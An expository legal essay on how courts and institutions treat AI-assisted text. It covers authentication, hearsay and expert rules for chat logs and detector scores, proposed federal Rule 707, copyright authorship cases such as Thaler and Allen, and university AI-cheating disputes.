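Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The judge need not agree, so a judge who thinks a chat log is only 40 per cent likely to be genuine can still let the jury see it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine.

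Authenticity in this sense doesn't depend on human authorship. The four-tonne report is authentic if it is the text the engineer signed, even though a chatbot wrote three-quarters of it. The five-tonne copy isn't authentic as the engineer's report, but the engineer could offer it as the copy the owner's employee altered.

The engineer can authenticate the chat log by testifying that the export matches the conversation. The owner, who didn't witness the conversation, might instead point to distinctive contents, such as measurements that otherwise appear only in the engineer's notebook.

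Rule 902 lets a party use a written certificate from a qualified person instead of a live witness, if the opponent gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generates, such as a version history or a provider's log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certificate usually reports that the copy and the original have the same hash. Matching hashes don't rule out edits made before the data was copied.

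A certificate with little detail may not be enough. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes a New York case in which prosecutors asked to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages. The judge refused to admit them all in advance because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. An exported chat log is similar to those spreadsheets, so its certificate should include the details in the handling note and explain how the export function works and what it leaves out.

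A court may let a forensic expert testify about only some aspects of a chat record. Expert Witness Profiler's *Legal Expert Was Barred From Testifying About the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that a court let one specialist explain the format and metadata of spreadsheets containing chats from the Sky network, but not how European police had captured or decrypted the messages. An expert who knows ChatGPT's export format might likewise be unable to testify about how OpenAI stores conversations.

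The owner can't get the log excluded just by saying that logs are easy to fake. Judge Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019). The appeal court in that case upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

### Hearsay

An out-of-court statement is hearsay if a party uses it to prove that it is true, and courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Under Rule 801, only a person can make a statement. A word processor's timestamp on a saved version, a detector's score and a chatbot's reply are therefore not hearsay.

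The engineer's prompts, by contrast, can contain a person's assertions, such as "A brace is missing on the east side." The owner can use that statement against the engineer, because the hearsay rule exempts an opposing party's own statements. If the engineer offers it to prove that the brace was missing, it is hearsay and needs an exception, such as the one for records that a business regularly keeps. The engineer could more easily offer the prompt as evidence of direction, to show that the engineer raised the brace before the chatbot did, because that use doesn't depend on the prompt being true. A prompt such as "make this more formal" asserts nothing, so it usually raises no hearsay problem.

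Some of the chatbot's words may still count as the engineer's. If the engineer typed the four-tonne limit and the chatbot only repeated it, a court should treat the number as the engineer's statement. The engineer also adopted the chatbot's sentences by signing the report, so the owner can use them as if the engineer had written them.

A person's account of a program's output can also be hearsay. If a technician writes a letter reporting a positive watermark test, the letter is the technician's statement even though the test result is not. In criminal trials, the Constitution also restricts such evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that an expert may not disclose another analyst's testimonial report to the jury as the basis for an opinion. A prosecutor would probably have to call whoever ran the watermark test as a witness.

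The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under Bellin's proposal, the officer would need a hearsay exception. Furman's committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, thinks hearsay law is a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee compares AI output to expert opinion instead. That seems the better analogy for a detector score, because the main question about a score is whether the method works, and few hearsay exceptions address that.

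### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Rule 702 allows expert opinion only if the party offering it shows that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely experts accept it.

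| Exhibit | Way to authenticate it | Possible hearsay | Need for an expert | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | The engineer's testimony, or a certificate with a hash | Prompts | Perhaps, to explain the export | Missing branches; doubt about who typed |
| Version history | A certificate describing how the program saves versions | Comments that people typed | Only for inferences, such as copying from keystroke timing | Reading too much into a gap or a paste |
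| Detector score | Testimony from whoever ran the test | A letter reporting the score | Yes | No proof that the method works on this kind of text |
| Watermark result | The provider's signed result | A letter reporting the result | Yes | The opponent can't repeat the test or check its error rate |

Detectors do better on some *Daubert* factors than their critics suggest. Researchers can test them, and Jabarian and Imas measured error rates near zero for Pangram. It is harder to show that a detector was reliably applied to the case. The owner's expert would need test results for technical reports that are partly human and partly AI, from the version of the detector that produced the score. An expert who only reports the percentage risks having the opinion excluded. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that blind reliance on an AI tool can lead to exclusion.

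The score might also simply be irrelevant. If the engineer admits that a chatbot drafted the report, a score of 98 per cent would not help the jury with questions about the load limit or the signature.

A watermark expert can explain the statistics but may not have access to the provider's detector. The provider's signature on a detection result shows where it came from, not that it is correct. Published tests of open-source versions can't establish how accurate the provider's detector is, because error rates in those tests changed with the model and the threshold.

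Experts on AI writing should take care when writing their own reports. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a ruling that excluded an expert's report under Rule 702 because the report cited sources that did not exist. The lawyer who retained the expert eventually admitted helping to prepare the expert reports and conceded that two AI tools had generated the citations.

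### Court decisions on detector results

No American court appears to have decided whether a text detector's score or a watermark result is admissible under Rule 702. The nearest rulings concern other AI output and come from state courts that use the older *Frye* test, which requires that the relevant experts generally accept a method. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) cites two, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in which the courts found no general acceptance. In *Puloka*, in Washington State, a defence expert had used AI to enhance a video. In *Weber*, in New York, an expert had checked financial calculations with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall the prompt. An expert who didn't save a detector's settings would have much the same problem.

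Courts have seen detector scores when students challenge university discipline, but in those cases the judge reviews the university's decision and does not rule on evidence for a jury. In *Newby v. Adelphi*, the professor had used a detector, and GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) records a Turnitin score of 100 per cent. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* explains that the student won because the university had not considered the student's evidence. In *Yang v. Neprash*, a doctoral student lost a suit against University of Minnesota officials, where the accusation rested on faculty judgement as well as GPTZero. Neither result establishes whether detectors are reliable, and according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths*, courts have decided these cases on procedure.

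Lawyers have begun to use AI-detector scores against each other. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) summarises a 404 Media report on a voting prosecution in the Northern District of Texas. Government lawyers ran defence filings through Pangram and told the court that the case had become "defense by ChatGPT". Mario Herrera, one of the defence lawyers, disputed the label and said the defence had used AI under time pressure after co-counsel's medical emergency. The report mentions no ruling on the scores. Some of the filings had already disclosed AI assistance, as a new local rule required, so the detector added little in those cases.

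### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it's unclear whether it applies when no expert testifies. The owner's office manager could paste the safety report into a detector and tell the jury that the screen showed 98 per cent. Furman's report gives a similar example, in which a witness who merely "pressed the button" testifies to a facial-recognition match. A judge might still exclude such testimony as more misleading than helpful, but no rule clearly requires the witness to show that the program works.

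The committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap, then rewrote it in May 2026.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that Rule 702 would cover if a witness gave it | The same, but only for "a product of artificial intelligence" |
| Test | Meets the requirements of Rule 702(a)–(d) | The same requirements, written out in full |
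| Expert to establish reliability | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required; other proof allowed in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Exemption | Output of "simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a court may accept without proof |
| Notice to the opponent | Not in the text | Required |

The new version defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A detector fits that definition, but a program that counts green words might not. The rule wouldn't apply to a chat log that a party offers only to show what the chatbot wrote, because that requires no expert opinion.

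The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice thought the rule too broad, because it could cover routine location data and surveillance footage. Others thought it too narrow, because it covers only evidence that the party offering it acknowledges is AI-generated. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant.

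Critics also said the rule was premature. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because it would stop parties from using AI to avoid the checks that apply to human experts, according to the group's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

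The draft note accompanying the new version is useful even without a rule. It suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps, whether someone can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result unless validation studies show a low error rate. A well-tested commercial detector could meet that standard for unaided essays but not for polished ones.

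On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new version for comment until technology experts and lawyers had examined it. Its report for the parent committee's meeting on 3 and 4 June listed Rule 707 for information only. The committee planned a conference on the rule for its next meeting, on 15 October in Boston. Before the conference, LCJ urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether an opponent could meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine.

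The committee does not appear to have announced a decision since the conference. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule can't take effect before December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay.

### Authenticity and accuracy under Rule 901(b)(9)

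Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants this provision repealed because accuracy is a different question from authenticity. For example, a Pangram printout is authentic if Pangram produced it, even if the result is wrong.

Treating the two questions as one can cause opposite mistakes. A party may argue that a program is accurate enough because a reasonable jury *could* find it so, a much easier test than Rule 702's. Or a judge may exclude a genuine record as inauthentic because nobody has proved that the system behind it is reliable. In a Mississippi case that the essay describes, data on a UPS truck's movements did not qualify as self-authenticating, partly because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

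The essay found only 19 federal opinions on the provision between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence relied on the provision in just two of them, and 13 mentioned a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the item. Repeal might therefore change little, though written opinions leave out the many routine records that nobody disputes. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, agreed that the reference to accuracy was misplaced but thought repeal could cause trouble for evidence from simple machines such as scales. The draft note to Rule 707 offers a sensible compromise, under which proof of reliability would also establish authenticity, but meeting Rule 901(b)(9) would not establish reliability.

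### The draft rule on disputed fabrications

Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, while a separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with evidence that one side says is an AI fake. Under 901(c), the challenger would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, so a judge who thought a chat log 40 per cent likely to be genuine would have to exclude it.

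The draft covers text as well as images and sound, but only fakes made with generative AI. It would cover a chat log fabricated with a chatbot, but not the warehouse report, where an employee typed "five" over "four". If the employee had asked a chatbot to make the same change, the stricter test could apply. Judge James Dever, who chairs the parent committee, asked why the rule should treat AI fakes differently from other forgeries. Capra replied that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect, which is true of video but much less true of one changed word.

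In a Federal Judicial Center survey, only 15 of 931 judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge, though a narrow majority of the others favoured amending the rules. The Justice Department's representative asked how a challenger could make the initial showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at which device an item came from and whether it was found among genuine files, the kind of clue that exposed Craig Wright's forgeries. The committee put this draft on the October agenda too.

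*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the council's guidance to judges is non-binding and applies existing principles rather than creating a new rule. Under the guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without looking at the other evidence.

### Germany and England

German civil courts have no juries and no general rule against hearsay. Under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the judge decides freely, on all the evidence, whether a factual claim is true, and must give reasons. The owner could submit the detector score without first passing a test like Rule 702, but the judge could give it almost no weight or appoint an expert to assess it. The law fixes the effect of some documents as evidence. Under section 371a, a valid qualified electronic signature makes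 a document appear authentic unless facts raise serious doubt that the signer made the declaration.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been working properly before its records could be used in an English criminal trial. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. That presumption helped prosecutors use data from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system against branch managers, who had little access to the evidence they needed to challenge it.

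A different safeguard still applies in criminal cases. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's representation of fact depends on information from a person, a party must prove that the information was accurate before using the representation as evidence of that fact. If an English prosecutor relied on the chatbot's description of the platform, the prosecutor would have to prove that the measurements the engineer had typed in were accurate.

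In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began consulting on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It distinguished evidence that software generates from evidence that a device captures or records. A detector score clearly belongs in the first category. A chat log is harder to place, because it is a record of a conversation in which software generated the replies.

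## Deciding whether a text has a human author for copyright

A copyright claimant may need chat logs and version histories to show that a person contributed enough of a text for the law to protect it. American, Chinese and European courts all look for a human contribution, but they disagree about whether instructing an AI system counts. American law protects what a person composes and gives little credit for directing an AI system or adopting its output.

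### The human author requirement in *Thaler*

Computer scientist Stephen Thaler built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register the copyright in a picture it had generated. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the application named the machine as the sole author and Thaler as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal. Judge Patricia Millett relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which includes provisions that make sense only if the author is human. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or widower.

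The ruling leaves open when an AI-assisted work can be copyrighted. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* quotes the judge's remark that the human author requirement "does not impede the protection of works made with artificial intelligence". Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had created the machine, but Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports that he had waived this argument by the time he reached the appeals court. The court therefore never decided how much a person has to contribute to count as the author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place but doesn't endorse it.

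The court in *Thaler* needed no evidence about how the picture was made, because the applicant had stated that a machine made it. Most writers will instead say they did a good deal of the work, and someone will have to decide whether that is true and whether it is enough for copyright.

### What the Copyright Office counts as authorship

Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), copyright depends on whether a person controlled the expression, meaning the particular words rather than the facts and ideas they convey. Using AI to assist a human author doesn't affect protection, but copyright doesn't cover material that AI generated without enough human control. The Office decides each case on its facts.

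A writer can claim three kinds of contribution to an AI-assisted text. The first is the writer's own expression that remains perceptible in the output, such as a paragraph that the writer typed into a prompt and the chatbot repeated. The second is a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated passages, and the third is creative changes to their wording. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone are not enough to establish authorship, based on the technology generally available in January 2025.

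In the warehouse case, the engineer could claim copyright in at least some of the 300 typed words but not in the chatbot's 900. Copyright doesn't protect the load limit, no matter who wrote it down, because it is a fact.

### Disclosing AI material on the application

An applicant for registration must tell the U.S. Copyright Office if a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, and must exclude that material from the claim. A short statement is enough. Applicants need not list their tools or work out the proportions of human and AI-generated material, according to the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The rule resembles the older one for a new edition of a public-domain novel, where the applicant can claim the new introduction but must exclude the novel.

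The Office says it has granted thousands of registrations for works made using AI. It receives about half a million applications a year and can't investigate how each text was written, so it relies on what applicants tell it. Sometimes it learns of an omission later. Kristina Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without disclosing that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. When the Office found out, it began cancelling the registration and issued a narrower one that covered Kashtanova's text and the way the text and pictures were selected and arranged, but not the pictures themselves.

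### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen's dispute with the Copyright Office is the American case that most directly tests whether prompting can be authorship, though it concerns a picture rather than a text. In 2022 Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. His application to register it didn't mention AI, but the Office knew from press coverage that he had used it and asked for his prompts.

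Allen refused to hand over his prompts, saying that this could be like explaining a magic trick. Instead, he described what they covered, such as subject, tone, colours, composition and style. He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four pictures each time, so he chose from roughly 2,500. He then retouched his choice in Photoshop and enlarged it. An examiner offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image, but he wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused to register it, and he sued.

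Allen argues that his repeated revisions, made over 624 prompts, easily meet copyright's low standard of originality. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his point that the picture could hardly be "garden variety" if it won an art competition. The U.S. Copyright Office replies that it never called the picture unoriginal, and objects instead that Midjourney supplied most of the originality. US law also gives no credit for effort alone, and the Office takes the hundreds of attempts as a sign that Allen could not control the result and had to keep trying until he got one he liked.

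The number of prompts is consistent with either control or luck. The sequence of prompts and pictures would be much better evidence. It would suggest control if Allen had asked for one fewer figure and got it, then asked for light from the left and got that too, but luck if each new prompt had produced an unrelated picture. Allen is best placed to show which happened, and he chose not to.

The Office used other people's prompts to show how much of an image Midjourney determines. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eyes. A request for a white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears and one with an ear missing. This is a sensible test of control because whatever varies between runs of one prompt can't have come from the prompt. But a three-word prompt is weak evidence of how much a long one can control. The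 Office's longer example, about an elderly hologram on a Star Trek spaceship, is more relevant, but it is the only one. The Office also argues that no prompt of Allen's could have specified every major element, but this is a guess, because it has never seen his prompt.

Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* describes Allen's argument that using AI is no different from using a camera. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photographer could own the copyright in a portrait even though a machine had recorded it. The comparison shows that using a machine doesn't rule out authorship, which the Copyright Office accepts. But the Court also identified the photographer's choices in posing the sitter, selecting the costume and arranging the light, while Allen has described his choices only in general terms.

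The comparison is stronger for a lucky snapshot. A photographer who catches a bird in flight may have controlled little except the moment and the direction of the camera, but few people would doubt that the photographer owns the picture. Allen argues that his choice among thousands of images is no more accidental. The Office answers that courts don't let photographers claim everything in the frame, and cites a 2013 case in which the copyright in a photograph didn't cover the subjects' pose or clothes. That is a good reason to limit Allen's rights in the Midjourney image, but a less convincing one to deny them entirely. The better distinction is that a photographer picks the moment and viewpoint before the picture exists, whereas Allen mainly picked among pictures that Midjourney had already generated.

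Allen also relies on a 1951 appeal decision about engravings copied from old paintings. The court suggested that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, the copyist could adopt the accidental variation and own the copyright in it. The Office points out that the slip would still be the copyist's own work, and that approving someone else's work has never made a person its author. This part of its argument is convincing. A person who signs an AI-written report may be held responsible for its mistakes even if they don't own the copyright in any of its sentences.

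The Colorado court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. McBrayer, a law firm, reported that both sides had finished their written arguments and expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still treated the case as undecided on 7 July.

Even a ruling might not settle much. The court reviews the Office's decision on the evidence the Office had, which doesn't include Allen's prompts. It will interpret the Copyright Act for itself, but it can set aside the Office's findings of fact only if substantial evidence doesn't support them. If Allen wins, the court will probably order the Office to reconsider his application rather than to register the picture.

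### What *Allen* means for text

With text, an examiner can compare the prompt and the output word for word. If a writer gives a chatbot the exact sentence to end a chapter with, and the chatbot uses it, the prompt completely determined the expression in that sentence. If the writer asks only for "a sad ending", the chatbot determines the words. The Office gives the similar example of a request for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, where the machine determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

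Older cases help with works that fall between those two. In one that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, a woman who told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform was not an author of the program, because she had only described what she wanted. In another, a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in detail how to combine them could be an author, because the printer only carried out his design. A writer who dictates a letter to speech-recognition software is like the man, while a writer who asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint is closer to the woman.

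A long plan for a story is harder to classify because copyright can protect a detailed plot as well as the sentences that tell it. A novelist who gives a chatbot a scene-by-scene outline may therefore own much of what the draft retains from that outline, but not the draft's wording. A plan for a technical manual would give the writer less, since it would consist mostly of facts and methods, which copyright does not protect.

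Chatbots also normally take the earlier conversation into account, which Allen's version of Midjourney apparently didn't do. The Office notes that nothing in the record shows his first 623 prompts affecting the 624th, and it says the case doesn't concern newer image systems that accept successive edits in plain English. A writer can tell a chatbot to keep the second paragraph, cut the third and move an example to the start. Those instructions might amount to a creative arrangement, though "make it more vivid" would still leave the expression to the machine. To prove the arrangement was theirs, the writer would need the whole conversation, including the rejected replies.

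### Chinese courts: direction counts, if the claimant can prove it

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat directing software as authorship. In 2019, a Shenzhen court held that a stock-market article written by Tencent's Dreamwriter software was protected by copyright. The court relied on the choices Tencent's staff had made about the data, the template and the conditions that triggered an article, although none of them had written that article sentence by sentence.

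In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court extended this approach to modern image generators in *Li v. Liu*. Li had used the program Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu had published it with a poem. Li had entered a long list of features to include and another of features to leave out, then adjusted the prompts and settings until satisfied with the result. The court found that these choices reflected Li's own aesthetic judgement and recognised Li as the author. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70).

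The Chinese judges accepted a comparison with cameras much like Allen's. Li also had better evidence, and could show the court how the picture was made and that changing individual prompts or settings produced a different picture. With Stable Diffusion, the same model, prompt, settings and starting number will usually produce much the same image, so a careful user can repeat the process. People who write with an online chatbot usually can't do this, because the replies vary and the provider may have replaced the model.

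The same court later refused to accept re-creations in place of original records, which is consistent with *Li*. A re-creation shows that someone could have made the picture by a certain process, but a claimant who already has the finished picture can keep adjusting the prompts until the result looks similar. The re-creation therefore proves little about the original choices unless dated records confirm that the claimant used the same prompts and settings at the time. A court in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, likewise rejected a claim to AI-generated pictures of a chair after the designer could neither reproduce them nor supply records of how they had developed.

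Allen would therefore have a better legal argument in Beijing than in Colorado, but he might still lose in Beijing because he would have to show the court the prompts he withheld from the Copyright Office.

### A European decision: the Prague court

In October 2023, the Municipal Court in Prague considered both the law and the evidence in a dispute over an AI-generated picture. The claimant had asked the image generator DALL-E to show two people's hands signing a contract in a formal setting, such as a Prague law office. A law firm then used the picture on its website without permission.

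The claim failed for two reasons. The claimant's own statement was the only evidence of who had made the picture, and the court found it insufficient. The court also held that the picture was not a protected work because it was not the creative product of a natural person, and that the prompt was at most an idea for a picture.

A saved log would have solved the first problem but not the second. The decision came from a court of first instance and doesn't bind courts elsewhere in Europe. It also concerned a single short prompt, so it is a poor guide to a text that a writer has heavily reworked. The general test in the EU is whether a work is its author's "own intellectual creation", and the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an 11-word extract could meet it. A writer who has rewritten a few sentences well might therefore hold copyright in them, even if a chatbot wrote the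 rest of the page.

### A 60,000-word book

Suppose a beekeeper publishes a guide with 20 chapters of about 3,000 words each. A chatbot drafted every chapter. The beekeeper then reordered the chapters, moved sections between them and rewrote 9,000 words. One prompt contained a 600-word story about losing a hive in a flood, which the chatbot repeated almost unchanged. The chatbot wrote the other 50,400 words.

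In the US, the beekeeper's claim would divide up roughly like this:

| Part of the book | Likely to be protected? | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 words rewritten as whole paragraphs | Yes | The chatbot's draft beside the final text, and a version history showing how the new text arrived |
| 2,000 words changed singly or in short phrases | Doubtful, because each change may involve little creativity | The same records |
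| The 600-word story | Yes | The prompt, showing the story before the chatbot replied |
| The order of chapters and sections | Yes, if the beekeeper chose it creatively | The chatbot's original order, a dated outline and any prompts about structure |
| The other 50,400 words | No, apart from their arrangement | No record would help, because prompts alone are not enough |

The 9,000-word figure is only a starting point, because comparing the draft with the final text would give the same figure if the beekeeper had pasted dull paragraphs into a second chatbot and asked for livelier ones. The version history or the second chatbot's log could show which happened.

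Chapters that follow the beekeeping year from spring to winter are in an obvious order, which may not be creative enough to protect. Organizing them around beginners' mistakes would give the beekeeper a better claim, unless the chatbot suggested that order. The beekeeper should keep the chat about structure even if the guide used none of the ideas in it, because the conversation may show that the chatbot proposed the seasonal order and the beekeeper rejected it.

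On the application, the beekeeper could claim "human-written text, and selection and arrangement of AI-generated text" and exclude "AI-generated text". The beekeeper wouldn't have to identify the 9,000 words on the form.

The registration of Elisa Shupe's novel *AI Machinations* shows how narrow such a claim can be. Shupe wrote the book with extensive help from ChatGPT. The Copyright Office first refused to register it, then in 2024 recognised Shupe as the author of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of AI-generated text. Shupe could object if someone copied the whole book, but the registration didn't cover the individual sentences. The beekeeper has a stronger claim because of the rewritten paragraphs and the flood story. Kashtanova's claim to the text was stronger still, since a person had written all of it.

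### Who raises the issue in an infringement suit

Suppose a rival publisher copies part of the guide and the beekeeper sues. The rival will normally be the one to raise the use of AI, either to challenge the whole copyright or to argue that nobody owns the copied pages. The beekeeper still has to prove that they own a valid copyright and that the rival copied protected material.

A timely registration helps with the first of these, because the court will presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are correct. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, these facts include who created the protected material and who owns it. The rival then needs evidence to rebut the presumption, such as the beekeeper's prompts, obtained through discovery. If registration came more than five years after publication, the court decides how much weight to give the certificate.

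The presumption doesn't cover the text that the beekeeper excluded. It also doesn't establish which sentences a human wrote, because the certificate describes them only in general terms. To show this, the beekeeper would have to mark up the copied pages and support the markings with the chatbot's draft and the version history.

The result then depends on what the rival took:

| What the rival copied | The beekeeper's position |
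|---|---|
| A chapter that the beekeeper never edited | Probably no claim, even if the rival copied every word |
| Two pages that the beekeeper rewrote | A strong claim |
| The whole book | A claim for the rewritten text, the flood story and the arrangement |
| The order of topics, with new sentences | A weak claim, unless the order is distinctive and the rival followed it closely |

If the beekeeper had registered the whole text without mentioning AI, the rival could attack the registration. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a certificate containing inaccurate information still supports a lawsuit unless the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The court must ask the Office whether it would have refused. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake of law, like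 a mistake of fact, can excuse an applicant. A beekeeper who had never heard of the disclosure rule might therefore keep the registration, but one who left AI off the form after the chatbot said to mention it probably would not.

Copyright exists without registration, so losing the registration doesn't destroy it. But the owner of an American work generally can't sue until the Office has registered the work or refused to, and usually can't recover statutory damages or lawyers' fees for infringement that began before registration. The beekeeper should therefore file a supplementary registration to correct the certificate before suing, while the omission still looks like a mistake.

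## Deciding accusations of undisclosed AI use

A university, publisher or conference usually decides for itself whether someone broke its rule on AI, whereas a judge decides whether someone keeps a copyright. If a student sues the university over its finding, American courts mostly ask whether it followed its own procedures and had a rational basis for the finding, and they seldom decide who wrote the essay.

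### *Newby v. Adelphi*

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay he had written with help from a tutor in a university support programme. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported Newby for using AI after the detector Turnitin scored it at 100 per cent. Oelze wrote that Newby admitted using Grammarly but denied that AI had produced the text.

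Newby objected in writing the same day. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which reportedly gave it a 0 per cent chance of being AI-written. On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer told Newby he had been found responsible and must attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal two days later.

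Justice Randy Sue Marber of the Supreme Court, Nassau County (a trial court), annulled both decisions on 28 January 2026 in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). For evidence, the ruling relies on an email that Oelze sent Newby the day after the finding. Oelze had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and wrote that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. He advised Newby to reply that the essay was not written with AI. The judge held that this email "at a minimum" undermined the accusation and left the decisions without a valid basis.

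That reading of the email is generous, because Oelze may only have been telling Newby how to word an appeal. The judge didn't decide whether Turnitin is reliable, whether the parents' detectors were right or whether Newby wrote the essay. Newsday reports from court papers that Oelze did not treat the score as conclusive on its own, and that his other reasons were that he found the essay too advanced for a first-year student and that it cited works he hadn't assigned.

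The procedural part of the ruling is more useful to other students. Adelphi argued that only its academic integrity code applied, but the judge held that its general conduct code did too. That code promised students an adviser of their choice and a meaningful opportunity to be heard. Newby never had such an adviser, and the officer who issued the finding had not considered the two contrary detector results. The same officer heard the appeal, so the right to appeal meant very little.

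The judge ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from Newby's record and cancelled the sanction, but did not grant his request for tuition fees. Steptoe describes a misconduct hearing before the finding, but the judgment mentions only a meeting with the professor and written exchanges.

Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn decisions like Adelphi's. *Fisher v New York Univ* (2026), decided about ten weeks later by the Supreme Court, New York County, followed that pattern. A nursing student dismissed for exam cheating that didn't involve AI brought the same kind of petition as Newby and lost, because the university had computer records of the cheating and had followed its rules.

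### The expelled Minnesota student

In August 2024, Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour exam whose instructions banned all AI tools. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that the graders thought his answers were unlike his earlier writing and found ideas in them that the course hadn't covered. They compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and some exact matches in wording. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response.

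Yang then had a formal hearing before a panel of five faculty members and students, where an advocate represented him and questioned witnesses. The panel voted unanimously against him on 15 November 2024, according to the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *Order of Dismissal* (2025). A vice provost who had not sat on the panel upheld the expulsion in January. Yang also lost his student immigration status.

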